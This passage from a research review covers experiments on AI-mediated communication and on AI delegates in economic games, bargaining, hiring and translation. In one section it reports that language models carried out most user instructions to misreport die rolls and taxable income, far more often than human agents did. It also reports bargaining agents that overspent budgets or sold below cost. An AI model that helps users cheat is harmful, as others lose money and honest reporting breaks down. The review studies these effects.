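In further sessions, participants saw a standing instruction to acknowledge others' points and find common ground, but received no AI suggestions. Their messages became slightly more positive, but assortativity did not change. These sessions took place in May 2026, about nine months after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned to the instruction or the AI. The comparison assumes that Americans would otherwise have behaved alike in the two periods.

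Participants made no changes to 96% of the AI suggestions they sent. The model therefore wrote some of the conciliatory messages that kept opponents in the same room. Huq and colleagues did not examine whether people felt as conciliatory as their messages sounded, or what would happen when the same people next met without the tool.

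## Games and bargaining in which an AI acts for a person

In the experiments so far, AI changed what people wrote, but people still decided what to do. A player in Bogliacino and colleagues' trust game could send a promise that ChatGPT wrote, but then chose whether to keep it. An AI delegate also makes that choice. If it rejects an offer or keeps all the money, the person it acts for bears the consequences, even if that person only typed an instruction.

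When an AI plays or bargains for a person, the other party has to predict how a machine will behave, and may feel less obliged to treat it fairly even though it represents a person. The user can influence the outcome only in advance, and may find it easier to ask the AI to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. The AI may also bargain better or worse than the user would. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately.

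### Five games with ChatGPT deciding for one player

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games online. In each pair, ChatGPT could make the decision for one of the players. Both players still received the payoffs, so anyone who took advantage of ChatGPT was taking money from a person. Another 647 people tried to tell the AI's decisions from human ones.

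The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a simple version of the trust game, in which the sender either kept 2 units of money or passed them on, tripling them to 6. In the stag hunt, two players who cooperated got 8 units each and two who defected got 4 each. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 1 and the defector 5, so cooperating was best only if the other player also cooperated. In the ultimatum game, one player proposed a split of 10 units and the other accepted or rejected it. A rejection left both with nothing. In the coordination game, each player picked one of five planets, and both earned more if they picked the same one.

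For some pairs, ChatGPT took over at random half the time, while for others, the player with AI support chose whether to delegate to it. In both cases, the partner made two decisions in every game, one in case a person was deciding and one in case ChatGPT was.

| Decision | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: passed on the money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: units returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
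| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picked the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: units offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: smallest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All seven differences are statistically significant and hurt the person ChatGPT was acting for. The small drop in units returned matters because a sender needs 2 units back to break even. When ChatGPT made the decision to trust, the sender's average profit fell from 0.55 units to 0.35.

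Part of the reason is that people cared less about fairness. In a questionnaire, participants said they were less concerned about equal outcomes when AI decided for the other person, and they rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative. The coordination game points to a different reason, because nobody gains by being unkind in it. Participants seem to have been less sure which planet a machine would pick. Having used ChatGPT before made little difference to how people reacted.

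The design may exaggerate these effects because participants made their decisions for a person and for ChatGPT within the same game, which encourages them to treat the two differently. Someone who receives one offer from one agent does not make that comparison.

### Who gains when the delegate is generous

Although people treated ChatGPT worse, average earnings rose in several games because ChatGPT was generous. It always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and in the ultimatum game it offered more than people did and accepted lower offers. In the prisoner's dilemma, this most benefited people who defected against it, because a lone defector earned 8 units and a lone cooperator 1. Two cooperators earned 5 each and two defectors 3 each.

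If two people each cooperate 56% of the time, each earns about 4.4 units on average. If ChatGPT plays for one of them and always cooperates, while the other cooperates 49% of the time, the average earnings are

user: 0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 1 = 2.96

partner: 0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 8 = 6.53

The pair earns 9.5 units instead of 8.7, but the user loses 1.4 and the partner gains 2.2. Only about 0.3 of the user's loss comes from the partner cooperating less, since the user would have earned 3.24 if the partner had still cooperated 56% of the time. The rest comes from ChatGPT's willingness to cooperate with anyone. A test that recorded only the pair's total would count this delegate as a success, even though it left its own user worse off.

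Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, so its choices are weak evidence of how current models would choose. The human players' reactions depend less on which model was used, because the players got no feedback about what ChatGPT had done.

### Secret and personalised delegates

In a third arrangement, players could delegate in secret, and their partners made a single decision without knowing whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. The penalty disappeared, even though people said afterwards that they expected others to delegate. On an index that combines all the decisions by their effect on payoffs, people scored 0.69 when they faced a person, 0.65 when they faced ChatGPT and 0.71 when they didn't know. Zhu and Molnar's readers likewise gave Alex most of the benefit of the doubt when they learned that AI might have written the email.

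A user therefore has reason to keep a delegate secret, but few people acted on it. They delegated 41% of decisions when nobody would know and 38% when the partner would. Both figures may be higher than in ordinary life, because delegating spared players from writing a short justification of their choice. A secret delegate would also be hard to detect. Raters who saw only the decisions beat chance in just one game, the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time.

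Half the participants could personalise ChatGPT by answering seven either-or questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. Their partners knew this but treated the personalised delegate no better than one that wasn't personalised. Partners thought the personalised delegate matched the other person's wishes more closely (1.94 against 1.54 on a scale from 0 to 4), but still didn't think it represented that person adequately. Seven answers describe a person only crudely, so a delegate with years of someone's messages might do better.

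People also seem to hold AI delegates to different standards than human ones. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, surveyed 2,658 people in the UK and the US about what is socially appropriate. They paid a bonus for naming the answer that most others would give, so the answers reflect shared norms more than private opinions. When a language model divided money on someone's behalf, participants judged its offers less appropriate than the same offers from a person, though they still agreed on which split was most appropriate. They also found it more acceptable to reject a machine's offer. But they disapproved no more of a machine that rejected an unfair offer for its user than of a person who did the same. People may therefore object less to a delegate that protects its user from a bad deal than to one that proposes such a deal.

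### Whether delegating makes people less honest

Delegating to an AI can also change how a person behaves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people one cent per point for the numbers they reported from ten die rolls. An honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. About 95% of people who reported the rolls themselves were honest.

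Some participants had a machine report die rolls for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to specify which number the machine should report for each possible roll, about 50% when they trained it by choosing one of three sets of examples, and only about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were much the same when people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more readily when they can get a machine to do it without explicitly telling it to lie.

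Part of the drop to 15% comes from how the study counts honesty. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a person who set it at random had a 14% chance of being counted as honest. The main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead, but the 15% still isn't a good estimate of the share of people who would refuse to cheat.

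Most users instruct today's delegates in ordinary language, which falls between these extremes. Of 390 people who wrote instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did so about as often with human agents as with machines. In a second task, people reported earnings that were subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They asked machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically clear difference. So writing instructions for an agent seems to make people less honest, but it matters little whether the agent is human.

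The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents fully complied with only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing lost them money. Language models complied with about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded. The best remedy was to add an explicit, task-specific ban on misreporting to the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well, and a company can't easily write a ban for every task in advance.

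Neither task included another player, so the results don't show whether people trust someone less when a delegate speaks for them. Delegation can also make people less selfish. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) found this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, using a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. But they also cite earlier experiments without AI, in which people who could choose a human agent to share money for them chose the least generous agents, and donations fell.

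### Adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people gain more when AI advises them or when it acts for them. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them to trade. A group's score was the value it gained from trading as a share of the maximum possible.

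Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each. As an adviser, the model suggested a move that the player could edit. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move, and the player couldn't veto it. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't see what they chose.

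When players were asked which they would use again, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control". But groups did best with the delegate. Earlier groups without AI scored 0.537 on average. The estimated gain was 0.084 (about 16%) with the delegate, 0.026 with the coach and 0.006 with the adviser.

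The evidence for the delegate's gain is weaker than these figures suggest. The gain is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033), but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10). The groups without AI came from a previous experiment, so players weren't randomly assigned to play with or without AI. The size of the gain is also a little suspicious. It would put groups with the delegate at about 0.62, even though players used the delegate for only about half their proposals and the same model scored 0.595 in simulations where it made every decision.

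Zhu, Thain and colleagues also report that the delegate helped people who didn't use it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Players who never used it for a proposal gained 21.6% more than players in groups without AI (*p* = 0.054 before correction, 0.16 after). If the delegate caused this, it would be a positive spillover, perhaps because its proposals gave everyone better trades to accept. But these players had chosen not to use the delegate, and Zhu, Thain and colleagues suspect that some were just good at the game. Players who ignored the adviser did no better than those without AI, although the adviser produced about as many good trades as the delegate.

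### How people filtered the AI's proposals

Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. Trades that began with an AI-assisted proposal created more value than trades people proposed alone, but much of the AI's advice never reached the other players. In adviser games, people asked for help with 55% of their proposals and edited 29% of the suggestions, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. Coaches had even less influence. Only 31% of players changed a proposal after feedback, and when responding to someone else's offer, they stuck with their first answer 96% of the time. People tended to prefer small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which seem fair but leave much of the possible gain unrealised.

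The totals from the study's trade data only partly support this explanation. Each total in the table is the number of accepted trades multiplied by the average value a trade created for both traders combined.

| Help available | Value from AI-assisted proposals | Value from proposals made alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 506 | 420 |
| Coach | 455 | 549 |
| Delegate | 526 | 578 |

The filter could explain the difference between the coach and the delegate, most of which comes from AI-assisted proposals. It explains the difference between the adviser and the delegate poorly, because AI-assisted proposals created nearly as much value in adviser games as in delegate games. Almost nine-tenths of that difference came from proposals people made alone, whose value editing can't have reduced. The delegate's trades may have left everyone better opportunities, or weaker players may have handed their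 turns to the delegate, so that stronger players made more of the remaining proposals.

Time pressure also discouraged people from using the adviser and the coach. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than 10 seconds to answer. Players who used the delegate had nothing to review. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that even swaps also signal good faith, which matters to people who will trade again but does not raise the score in a single session with strangers.

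### When both sides send an agent

The chip game had no fixed buyers or sellers, and agents usually dealt with people. In commerce, both the buyer and the seller may use agents, and the side with the better agent may get the better deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models haggled with one another over real products, from electronics to houses, in simulations without human participants. Stronger models got better prices, and the choice of seller agent mattered more than the choice of buyer agent. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyer agents differed by only 2.6 percentage points in the discounts they obtained, while a GPT-3.5 buyer's discounts varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller.

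Some agents also failed the people they represented. Buyer agents sometimes went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and some seller agents sold below cost. Buyer agents with a large budget settled sooner and got smaller discounts, although they were told to get the lowest price. A person who tells an agent the most they can afford may therefore pay more.

A trial with real goods found a similar difference between models. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded for a week on behalf of employees at the company's San Francisco office. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 for 69 participants. Sellers represented by Opus, the stronger model, earned $2.68 more per item than others, and buyers represented by it paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a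 tenth of the average price of about $22. People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

It is harder to assign blame for a bad deal when an agent does the bargaining. People who bargain for themselves can see how the other side behaves and judge whether it was fair. A user whose agent bargains badly may not learn that anything went wrong, and may never blame the agent, the other person or the company that made the agent. As far as anyone reported, the colleagues in Project Deal stayed on good terms, but some of them had paid more or earned less because of the model they happened to get.

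The outcome of a negotiation depends on the instructions people give an agent as well as on the model. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. Outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly, even though the agents were similar. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) raises the concern that a systematic error could recur in many deals, because firms can use agents to bargain with suppliers too small to justify a human negotiator.

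### What the label AI costs a bargainer

An agent's skill helps only if other people will deal with it on fair terms. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) measured how people treat a supposed AI that behaves no differently from a person. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and steadily less as time passed.

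Godazgar and colleagues analysed data from 2,234 participants. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, and players did not see their own label. Some participants read that the AI players were independent agents, and others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence per round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled human.

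Players can earn less because others leave them out of a deal or because they get a smaller share when included. Those with the human label were part of 88.2% of final agreements and earned 99.6 pence on average when included. For those with the AI label, the figures were 83.5% and 87.3 pence. The gap between the two groups splits into

exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × 93.5p = 4.4p

worse terms: (99.6p − 87.3p) × 0.859 = 10.6p

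Here 93.5 pence is the average of the two payoffs, and 0.859 is the average of the two inclusion rates. Exclusion therefore accounts for 29% of the gap and worse terms for 71%. (The total is 15.0 pence instead of 15.4 because this calculation weights every round equally.) In an earlier study of the same game, women earned less than men, mostly because they were excluded more often. A company that monitored only whether people with delegates got deals would miss most of the penalty found here.

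Players labeled as AI got worse terms from the opening offer. When players labeled human faced one opponent of each label, they offered 3.3 points to the one labeled human and 2.4 to the one labeled AI. The gap was similar when the player making the offer was labeled AI, as expected, since players didn't know their own label. Even when all three players agreed on a split, those labeled AI received less. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

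Describing the AI as a person's delegate hardly narrowed the gap, which was 14.8 pence per round with that description and 16.0 pence when the AI was described as an independent agent. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a set limit, narrowly failed, so the data can't rule out a modest difference between the two descriptions. But the results offer little support for the hope that people will treat an AI fairly once they know it represents someone.

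The experiment isolates the effect of the label well, as the studies of labelled messages do, but with money at stake. About 9% of participants said they doubted that the AI players were really AI. A greater concern is that nearly a third of those who joined a group are missing from the analysis, and Godazgar and colleagues could not tell whether people dropped out more often with one label than the other.

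The penalty mainly moved money from one player to another. The three players together earned an average of £2.30 to £2.42 per round, whatever the mix of labels. Players earned 76.8 pence each in groups with only AI labels, about 5% less than the 80.5 pence in groups with only human labels. The loss was largest, at about 22 pence, for a single AI among two humans. The replicant effect among Airbnb hosts also depended on a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles.

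### Groups in which the label makes no difference

Some experiments find no detectable drop in cooperation when people believe a group member is an AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), three people and a computer-controlled player repeatedly decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Half the groups believed that the fourth player was human and half that it was an AI. Across 236 participants, average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two conditions, and the analysis ruled out a difference of 5 tokens or more in either direction. Participants then played a prisoner's dilemma with another member of the group, and the label again made no detectable difference.

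Two features of the game explain much of the contrast with Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining experiment. Players saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell what the AI had done. Everyone also received an equal share of the pot, so players could not favour or punish one member, whereas players in the bargaining experiment chose how many points each person got. Mutzner and colleagues call the equivalence "bounded" because players had limited information.

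The experiment may also have been too insensitive to show reactions to the fourth player. This player contributed everything in some groups and nothing in others, but that made no clear difference to what people contributed. If people hardly reacted to a member who contributed nothing, they were unlikely to react to its label. The statistical evidence is also a little weaker than it looks, because the analysis treats members of a group as independent although they respond to one another's contributions. Accounting for that would widen the margin of error, but the margin would have to grow by more than a third before a difference of 5 tokens became plausible.

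Conversation may be another way to remove the penalty. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% when they could chat with it once before each game. When people could chat before every round, those playing the AI cooperated about 8 percentage points more than those playing a human. This gap was borderline statistically significant and had faded by the last few games.

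The partners behaved differently, so this comparison does not test the effect of the label alone. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating and seldom defected first, so people had good reason to cooperate with it. It also played for itself, not for a person who would gain or lose. Still, the result suggests that part of the penalty comes from doubt about what a machine will do, and that an agent can reduce this doubt by stating its intentions and acting on them. Players in the bargaining experiment could not talk, and ten rounds of offers alone did not remove the penalty. The review *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports that studies disagree about how people respond to an AI negotiator's tone. Some find that people react similarly to AI and human negotiators, and others find important differences.

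Labels therefore seem to matter most when people can single out the AI, choose how much to give it and have little else to judge it by. This describes a one-off purchase from a stranger's agent better than it describes a shared team budget or a long negotiation with the same agent.

### Whether delegates earn back the penalty

Someone deciding whether to use an AI delegate needs to compare what it gains them with what other people hold back because it is an AI. No study covered here measured both for a delegate that bargains better than its user and is known to be an AI. Zhu, Thain and colleagues measured the gains but hid the use of AI from the other players. Godazgar and colleagues measured how much people held back, but no AI played. Dvorak and colleagues came closest because they used real AI decisions and partners who knew about them, but their delegate gave away its user's money in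 some games.

A rough calculation shows how large the gain would have to be. If a delegate raises its user's earnings by a share *g*, and the label then lowers them by a share *p*, the user comes out ahead when

(1 + *g*)(1 − *p*) > 1, which means *g* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The "about 18%" penalty in the bargaining game is 17.5% before rounding, so a delegate would have to raise earnings by about 21% to offset it. The estimated increase in the chip game is 16%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 30%. On these figures, the typical user of an openly disclosed delegate would lose slightly, but a small gain or a considerable loss would fit the data almost as well.

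The calculation takes numbers from two different games and assumes that the two effects multiply, which may be wrong. Trading chips created value, so a player who declined a good offer because it came from an AI would also lose money. In the bargaining game, players divided a fixed number of points, so anyone who gave the AI less could keep more. People may therefore penalise a delegate less when they need what it offers. The 16% also includes the effects of other players' delegates, so it may not be what one person would gain if they were the only one using a delegate.

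Using a delegate looks better when everyone has one. Godazgar and colleagues' all-AI groups earned only about 5% less than all-human groups. The people most exposed to losses are those who start using a delegate while most others still bargain for themselves.

People who delegated to an AI could avoid the penalty by hiding it, since partners who didn't know who was deciding treated the AI like a person. In the European Union, the AI Act's disclosure rule will often prevent this when an agent talks to the other side itself. The rule protects the other party's right to know, but the experiments suggest that the agent's user may get worse terms as a result. Dvorak and colleagues argue that transparency should therefore come with measures that give people grounds to trust the systems, such as rigorous independent testing.

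## Evidence from AI tools in everyday use

Unlike players in a laboratory game, shoppers, employers and students who encounter AI-written text in everyday life usually don't know they are being studied, and they care about the purchase, the job or the grade for its own sake. But researchers have to rely on what a platform records, such as purchases, hires and minutes spent, which depend only partly on trust.

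### Machine translation on eBay

Before 2014, when a shopper in Mexico searched eBay in Spanish, Bing Translator turned the search into English and the item titles into Spanish. That year eBay replaced Bing with its own system, which translated "ropa femenina" as "women's clothing" instead of "clothes female". *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) treats the switch as a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes conditions for some people and not others without any researcher arranging it.

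Three linguists judged translations of the 500 most common searches, and at least two of the three accepted 91.4% of the new system's translations and 84.4% of Bing's. The study therefore estimates the effect of somewhat better translation rather than the effect of introducing translation where there was none.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the growth of US sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with the growth of their exports to other countries. If *T* stands for exports to the first group, *C* for exports to the second, and 0 and 1 for the periods before and after the switch, the effect is

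(ln *T*₁ − ln *T*₀) − (ln *C*₁ − ln *C*₀)

This is called a difference-in-differences estimate. Subtracting the second group's growth removes the effect of anything that raises exports everywhere, such as Christmas shopping. The estimate ranged from 17.5% to 20.9%, depending on how many months the comparison covered. It assumes that exports to the two groups would otherwise have grown alike, as they had in the year before the switch.

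The comparison would overstate the effect if sellers with limited stock sent goods to Mexico that they would otherwise have sold to China, because sales in the comparison group would then fall. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used US exports outside eBay to the same Latin American countries as the comparison, since eBay's exports are too small relative to that trade to distort it. The result was similar.

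The version published in 2019 gives a lower headline figure of 10.9%. It compares items with long and short titles, since better translation should matter more when there are more words to translate. MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch* reports that exports rose by 1.06% for each extra word in the title, so 10.9% is roughly the gain for a ten-word title. The two figures also cover different changes. The online appendix to *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019) says the 17.5% estimate includes both the new translation of searches, from May 2014, and the new translation of titles, from July. The appendix also reports gains of 13.9% for British exports to France, Italy and Spain, and 17.1% for exports to Russia, although sanctions over Crimea make the Russian figure harder to interpret.

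A buyer who pays a foreign seller is trusting a stranger, but a rise in sales need not mean a rise in trust. A small model in the appendix helps separate the two. In the model, people buy an item if their gain from it exceeds the trouble of understanding a foreign listing, and the gain grows in proportion to the price. If a badly translated listing is $12 worth of trouble, a buyer who would gain $10 from a $10 item and $100 from a $100 item skips the first and buys the second. Better translation therefore adds sales mainly among cheap items.

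Fear of being cheated should work differently, because the sum at risk grows with the price just as the gain does. A fall in that fear should help cheap and expensive items about equally. In Latin America, exports rose by 19.3% for items under $10 and by 13.4% for items at $200 or more, which points towards easier shopping rather than greater trust. The evidence isn't decisive. Inexperienced buyers responded more than experienced ones (17.6% against 11.5%), but either explanation could account for this, since newcomers to eBay probably find listings harder to understand and strangers harder to trust.

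The study measured trade between strangers, not how buyers regarded the sellers. Product titles also leave little room for the errors of tone that caused trouble in Robertson and Díaz's role-plays, where people talked through a translator. The increase in trade therefore does not show that translation would be equally harmless in a conversation about a late delivery.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

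Tailoring a job application takes effort. If good workers find that effort easier, a tailored application is a sign of a good worker, which economists call a costly signal. When a chatbot can tailor an application in seconds, anyone can send that signal, so it no longer helps employers decide whom to trust with the job.

Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this in *Making Talk Cheap* with records from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, submitted between January 2021 and July 2024, and split the data at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

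To measure tailoring, they had a language model from Meta, Llama 4 Maverick, give each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five criteria concern engagement with the particular job, such as whether the worker has understood its goal. Four are general, such as clear English. If *E* is the total for the first five and *G* the total for the other four, the proposal's score is

*s* = (18/28) × (2*E* + *G*)

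which runs from 0 to 18. A proposal almost identical to another from the same worker gets no points for engagement.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how much employers would pay for a better score. If employers are equally likely to hire two applicants, one with a higher score and a higher price, the price difference is what the higher score is worth to them.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
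|---|---|---|
| Average score, 0 to 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Worth of one extra point to employers | about $9 | about $3 |
| Worth of a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star finish, per point | 1.7 percentage points | none detected |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |

The fall per standard deviation (42%) is smaller than the fall per point (almost two-thirds) because scores became more spread out. Employers could therefore still see differences between proposals, but they paid less attention to them.

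They had good reason to. Before ChatGPT, workers whose proposals scored higher were more likely, once hired, to finish the job and earn a five-star rating. In the later data, which cover 1,659 hires, that link had disappeared, and a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Workers who spent more time on an application were still more likely to finish the job with five stars, but that time could no longer be judged from the proposal. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

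This is the closest field data come to a trust game. The employer risks money on a stranger, as player A does, and a job finished with five stars stands in for what player B returns. By that measure, AI weakened the match between trust and trustworthiness described in the earlier example of reliable players and cheats. In Bogliacino and colleagues' laboratory game, by contrast, people kept promises at the same rate whether or not ChatGPT had written them. One difference is that a promise commits its sender, whoever wrote it, whereas a tailored letter was informative only because it took effort to write.

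The comparison is weakened by the number of applications per job, which more than doubled. An employer with 63 letters to read may skim them all, whether or not they suspect AI. Galdin and Silbert limited their main estimate to applications that the employer had probably looked at, judging from clicks and rankings, but these also increased, from about 12 per job to 17.

In a simulated market where proposals carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation is based on data from before ChatGPT, and it describes a more extreme case than the real market had reached by 2024, when employers were still willing to pay something for a better proposal. Actual hiring had changed little overall. Employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, and workers completed them at 99% of it.

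### Applicants who did not use the tool

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looks more closely at one change on the same site. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched a button that writes a cover letter from the job post and the worker's profile. Only workers with a Plus membership or higher could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. The data, which Cui and colleagues revised and extended in a November 2026 version, cover 5.8 million applications over eight months.

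Access to the button made a worker's letters more tailored by about 0.16 standard deviations, and using it made a letter more tailored by 1.31 standard deviations. The second estimate uses access as an instrument, as Hohenstein and colleagues did with smart replies. Workers with access also got 5.2% more callbacks, meaning private messages from the employer, but this gain did not hold up in checks of whether the two groups would have followed the same trend without access. The groups already differed before the launch, when workers who later got access sent 19 applications in an active week and the others sent two.

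The change was clearer across the market as a whole. The link between a tailored letter and a callback weakened by 52% after the launch, starting in the first month, and the link with a job offer disappeared. The number of applications did not jump, so crowding is a weaker explanation for this drop than for the one Galdin and Silbert found.

The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for letters written without the button, falling by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. If the 36% drop reflects employers who had grown sceptical of all polished letters, it is a spillover in real hiring decisions, and people who still write their own letters get less credit for the effort. The figure may overstate the spillover, because some of the workers who didn't use the button were probably using ChatGPT, which the platform doesn't record.

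Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailored letters more than newcomers did (51% against 29%). They also relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake. The link between these scores and callbacks grew 22% stronger. This probably explains why Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in pay. Some of the harm may therefore fall on new workers, who have no reviews yet. A school-leaver's first employer or a college admissions office has no such score to use, so the same loss of information could do more harm there.

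Workers sent more than three-quarters of the letters written with the button within a minute. For the same worker, spending an extra 3.2 minutes on a letter was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, which is large compared with the average chance of 0.44%. The extra time may not have caused the difference, since people may put more effort into applications for jobs that suit them. The result is surprising given Galdin and Silbert's finding that AI-written proposals scored lower on tailoring when workers spent longer on them. If both findings hold, employers were responding to something in the edited letters, or in the people who edited them, that measures of tailoring miss.

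Both studies measured whom employers chose to talk to and hire. Those choices are trusting behaviour, but neither study shows whether an employer who passed over an applicant thought the applicant was dishonest, lazy or no different from the rest.

### Email assistants and teachers' feedback

When a platform launches a feature only for paying members, researchers have to adjust for the differences between members and everyone else. Some employers have avoided this problem by assigning access at random. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave a random half of several thousand office workers an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software. Workers with the tool spent over an hour less on email each week than those without it, but about the same amount of time in meetings.

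That result concerns the sender's time. Senders could save the same number of hours whether their colleagues got quicker, clearer answers or replies nobody had thought about. Colleagues of people with access received AI-assisted email whether or not they had the tool themselves, so simply comparing the half with access to the half without would miss any effect that reached both.

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying the recipient. It reports a randomised trial in autumn 2025 in an upper-level machine learning course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. The teaching assistants had to grade the students' answers, but written feedback was optional and had been rare. After they graded an answer, a browser extension randomly showed them either an AI draft of feedback or nothing. They could send the draft, edit it or ignore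 it.

Assistants gave feedback on 10.8 percentage points more of the answers when a draft was on the screen, and their feedback was about 40 characters longer. They spent about ten seconds more per answer at the feedback stage, because they were now giving feedback that they would otherwise have skipped. In interviews, they described the drafts as a starting point that helped them put into words what they already had in mind.

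This outcome is close to cooperation because the assistants voluntarily made a little extra effort to help other people. The tool prompted effort that would not otherwise have happened, whereas in most experiments on AI-written messages it replaces effort that the recipient would have valued. The effect faded somewhat later in the semester, when assistants gave less feedback and used fewer drafts, but the gap between answers with and without a draft remained.

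Students found the feedback about equally useful with and without AI drafts (a difference of 0.01 points, with a standard error of 0.06). Expert evaluators generally preferred the AI-assisted feedback because it was more specific. The students' ratings are hard to compare because students could rate only the feedback they received, and the AI drafts led to comments on answers that would otherwise have received none. The two sets of ratings therefore concern somewhat different answers.

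The usefulness ratings were also not ratings of the assistants. The study could hardly have detected a change in how far students trusted their assistants, because each answer was randomized separately. A student would get AI-assisted comments on one question and unassisted comments on the next, and would form a single opinion of the assistant from both. Measuring trust would have required assigning each student or each assistant to one condition. With only 11 assistants, a few unusually keen or sceptical ones could then have determined the result.

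### What users say about their own use

Click records don't show why people use AI, or what they withhold from it. Falip and Gauducheau (2024), in *Do we really want AI answering on our behalf?*, gave 56 French engineering students 18 invented emails and text messages to answer. For each, the students could circle one of Google's smart replies, write their own answer or combine the two. They used only a smart reply in 36% of cases, only their own words in 36%, and both in 28%.

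Students were most willing to use suggested replies when they only needed to confirm that they had received something or would do something. When the sender was disappointed that the student had missed a meeting, 51 of the 56 students wrote their own answer and one chose a smart reply. Students who wanted to apologize had to write their own answer, because none of the 138 replies that Google's software offered across the scenarios contained an apology.

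In follow-up interviews with 13 of the students, several said they expected the recipient to notice a canned answer and take it as a lack of interest. One used this deliberately, describing a short generic reply as "the code to express that I'm angry". In that case, a recipient who inferred a lack of interest would be right. A product team that measured success by counting taps would count the angry reply as a success.

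The survey is a poor guide to how often people use smart replies. Falip and Gauducheau had removed unsuitable suggestions beforehand, and the students answered on paper, where circling a suggestion is faster than writing a reply. Almost two-thirds of the answers included a suggestion, compared with Google's old figure of 12% for mobile replies in its Inbox app. Nobody received these messages, so the students' beliefs about recipients were not tested.

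Other people use AI to decide what to say and then write the message themselves. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, call this AI-guided communication. The AI doesn't write or edit the message, so this falls just outside the usual definition of AI-mediated communication, and the recipient has almost nothing to detect. Between June and August 2025, Wan and Hwang interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on dealing with others.

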